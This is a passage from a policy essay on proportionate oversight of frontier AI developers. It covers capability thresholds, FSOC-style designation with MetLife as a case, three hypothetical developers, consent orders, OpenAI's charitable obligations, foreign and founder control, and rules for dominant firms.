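One possible next step is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules have legal force. American stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine them or bar them from the business. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering one for AI and describes a version that would bind every frontier developer. A government agency would supervise it, and companies could appeal its decisions to that agency and then to the courts. This would fix the accord's biggest weakness, although the developers might still have too much influence over their own rules.

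Published rules would also help the companies. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. If so, a developer can follow every public commitment and still not know whether it may release its next model.

### How regulators singled out MetLife

Some duties should apply to only a few companies, and financial law shows how a general rule can pick them out. After the rescue of AIG, Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which automatically placed banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. The Act also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that could individually designate other financial companies for stricter supervision if their distress might threaten the country's financial stability.

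The council first looked for companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also passed one of several other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. It then studied each remaining company in more detail. Designating a company required the votes of two-thirds of the members, including the treasury secretary. The company could ask for a hearing and challenge the designation in court, and the council had to reconsider the designation every year.

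In 2013 and 2014, the US Financial Stability Oversight Council designated GE Capital and the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife for stricter supervision. GE Capital then sold or closed much of its business, and the council released it in 2016. A good designation lets a company choose between accepting the supervision and removing the reason for it.

MetLife went to court instead and won in March 2016. Judge Rosemary Collyer found that the council had ignored its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into trouble. The council had assumed that MetLife was already in trouble and considered only what would happen next. She also faulted it for not considering what designation would cost MetLife. The government dropped its appeal in 2018.

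Some supporters of the council thought she had asked for too much, because nobody can predict a financial crisis precisely. Predicting an AI disaster would be even harder, and a council that had to calculate the probability of one at a particular developer might never designate anyone. Congress could avoid this by instead requiring evidence of a dangerous ability or a serious security weakness, both of which officials can test for.

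A law of this kind reduces the constitutional risks of naming a company in a statute, because officials apply published criteria and the company can respond. But designation is slow. MetLife's took about 17 months after the company learned it had reached the final stage of review, and an AI developer might release several models in that time. The basic duties should therefore begin automatically at a threshold, and designation should be used to add duties or to cover a model that the threshold missed.

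### Three invented developers

Suppose there are three developers called Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder is a large company with one of the world's best models. Birch has 40 employees and used an efficient new method to train a model that is as good as Alder's at hacking and biology. Cedar is a rich retailer that has spent billions on AI with little success.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
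| Calculations used in training | 5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $30 million | $80 billion |
| Annual spending on AI research | $12 billion | $60 million | $2 billion |
| EU duties for systemic risk | Yes | Yes | No, unless designated |
| State duties for all frontier developers | Yes | No | No |
| Extra state duties for large developers | Yes | No | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger | Yes | No | Yes |

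Every system covers Alder. The American state laws don't cover Birch at all, although its model is as dangerous as Alder's. A purely firm-based rule could have the opposite problem and cover Cedar, a retailer whose model nobody would use to make a weapon.

Alder and Birch should both have to guard their model weights, report serious incidents and let an independent body test their models before release, because a virus made with Birch's model would do as much harm as one made with Alder's. The tests would matter even more if Birch wanted to publish its weights.

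Cost is a reasonable objection. A $5 million audit would take 0.025% of Alder's revenue but 17% of Birch's. A public body could test Birch's model for free, as Britain's AI Security Institute might, and Birch could skip the yearly company-wide audit. But the government shouldn't waive the tests, because they are meant to protect people who have no connection with Birch.

Alder should have the wider duties too, because it has thousands of employees, secret research methods and unreleased models that help to develop new ones. It should have an outside auditor, make a senior person responsible for risk, and report regularly on its internal use of AI. Whatever its size, Birch would need to do most of this if it began using its models to automate its own research.

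Cedar needs much less. Officials should know that it is spending $2 billion a year on AI research, and it should tell them promptly if a model shows a dangerous ability. A short yearly report would probably be enough, and it would give officials a contact at the firm in case one of its experiments succeeded.

Finding Birch is the difficult part. The EU's threshold would cover it today, but at the same rate of progress, a similar company could match Birch's model 16 months later with only 10^25 calculations. Officials could require developers to give any general-purpose model they offer to the public a short standard test of hacking and biological knowledge. A model that scored highly would then need the full tests. Because the short test would be mandatory, a company couldn't avoid the rule by not checking its model for these abilities.

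This wouldn't catch a company that never released its model. Cloud providers could tell the government when a customer rents enough computing power to train a capable model, but a very efficient developer might still escape notice. It would then matter that employees who report dangers are protected, and the state laws already give them some protection.

### Facts that belong to one developer

A developer may also need special oversight because of its past or its owners. Neither depends on how capable its models are, so a rival with an equally capable model may not need the same oversight.

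A company that has broken the law or a serious safety commitment gives officials a reason to watch it more closely than its rivals. American regulators often do this through a consent order, a settlement in which a company accepts duties that the regulator or a court can enforce. After repeated privacy failures, Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 and accepted an independent privacy assessor under an order lasting 20 years.

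In 2018 the Federal Reserve stopped Wells Fargo from growing beyond its existing size until its management improved, after staff had opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The limit lasted until June 2025. A condition like this is usually better than a fixed term, because the company can end the oversight sooner by correcting the fault and can't simply wait for it to expire.

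If investigators blamed poor monitoring for OpenAI's slow discovery of the Hugging Face break-in, an outside monitor could check the company's test environments until OpenAI had passed, for example, two yearly inspections without a serious fault. The monitor would not need authority over OpenAI's prices or choice of customers.

An investigation alone doesn't justify an order against a company. In September 2026 an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The inquiry covers the industry and isn't a finding against any of them. There would be grounds for an order against one company only if the inquiry produced evidence about that company.

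OpenAI began as a charitable nonprofit in 2015. State attorneys general enforce laws that generally require a charity's assets to keep serving its purpose. So when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to oppose the change.

The attorneys general obtained several promises from OpenAI in return. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must disregard shareholders' profits and consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The OpenAI Foundation keeps its powers over directors and releases, which it exercises partly through a safety committee. The attorneys general also get advance notice of important changes to how the company is governed.

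Anthropic was never a charity, so it doesn't owe the public the duties in the OpenAI terms, even though its models may be as dangerous as OpenAI's. Its founders chose to set up its trust. The OpenAI terms are therefore a poor model for a general safety law, although Congress could require every developer to have a similar safety committee for other reasons.

These obligations should last as long as the Foundation has charitable assets in the company. Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, became a for-profit company in 1996, and more than $3 billion went to two new charitable foundations. Once a charity has received full value and sold its shares, the state has little reason to keep supervising the company as a former charity. But OpenAI's Foundation also has the power to stop an unsafe release. It is hard to put a fair price on that power, so the attorneys general should be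 very reluctant to let the Foundation sell it.

A government that gives a developer a grant or a loan can reasonably check how the money is used and recover it if the developer breaks its promises. It could also limit executives' pay or payments to shareholders. Banks that took public money in the 2008 crisis had to accept limits on pay, and ten large ones repaid about $68 billion in June 2009, partly to escape those limits.

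Oversight should be in proportion to the public money a company receives. A $100 million grant for medical research justifies auditing the research, but it doesn't entitle officials to approve every chatbot the company releases. The oversight should end when the company repays a loan or completes the work a grant paid for.

**Foreign control.** A foreign government that controls a developer might obtain its model weights or interfere with the armed forces' software. US officials can require the company to appoint American directors, limit who sees sensitive research and inspect the company's security. BAE Systems, a British company, works on secret American defence projects through a US subsidiary under an agreement with such terms.

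Foreign ownership matters mainly when the owners can influence the company or see its secrets. A foreign fund with 2% of the shares, no votes and no access to research poses little danger. Large developers will have to give Illinois information about their ownership, which should make control easier to notice. The special terms should end once the foreign owner has sold its controlling stake and officials have checked that it no longer has access to the company's systems.

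Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta but owns a much smaller share of the company, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. When one person controls most of the votes, other shareholders can't remove a chief executive who ignores safety warnings or trains a secret loyalty into a model.

Every large developer should have at least two senior people approve important changes to a model's training, let an outside body check for hidden loyalties, and allow employees to report problems directly to a regulator. Officials should check these precautions more often where one person can overrule everyone else, until nobody has that power. These measures would be more useful than giving the other shareholders more votes, which might not help the public because those shareholders may care even more about quick profits than the person in control does.

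Shares with extra votes could instead have a time limit. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, recommends ending them within seven years of a company's listing. That deals with the shareholders' complaint, but AI can change a lot in seven years.

Utility-style rules on equal treatment, separation of businesses and ease of switching would suit a dominant developer, meaning one that most customers couldn't avoid. They shouldn't apply to a model with few customers just because its owner is rich or the model is dangerous.

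In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can impose special rules on a company for five years if it decides that the company has "strategic market status" in a particular activity. It must investigate again before renewing them. In October 2025 it gave Google this status in online search but left out its Gemini chatbot. That was sensible, because strength in search doesn't prove strength in chatbots, although the regulator may have to reconsider if people use Gemini as their main way to search.

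### Matching oversight to its reason

More than one row of this table can apply to the same company. OpenAI, for example, has a capable model and a charitable origin. If its Foundation sold all its shares, OpenAI would still have to test its models like any other developer.

| Justification | Scope | Fitting oversight | When it should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model has dangerous abilities | Every developer of such a model, whatever its size | Independent tests, secure weights, incident reports, power to stop a release | When the model no longer adds much danger |
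| Large-scale frontier research | Every developer above a spending threshold | Audits, a senior risk officer, reports on internal use | When spending stays below the threshold |
| A bad record | The company that broke the rules | Consent order, outside monitor | When it has corrected the fault and passed inspections |
| Charitable origin | OpenAI, or any other developer holding a charity's assets | Attorneys general enforce the charitable purpose | When the charity has received full value, including for its control |
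| Public money | The company that received it | Spending audits, repayment terms, limits on payouts | When it has repaid the money or done the work |
| Foreign control | Any developer that a foreign owner can influence | Security agreement, approved directors, limited access | When the owner no longer has control or access |
| One person's voting control | Any large developer that one person controls | Shared approval of training changes, more frequent outside checks | When nobody can overrule everyone else |
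| Dominance | A company that customers can't avoid | Equal treatment, separation, easier switching | After a fixed term, unless a new investigation renews it |
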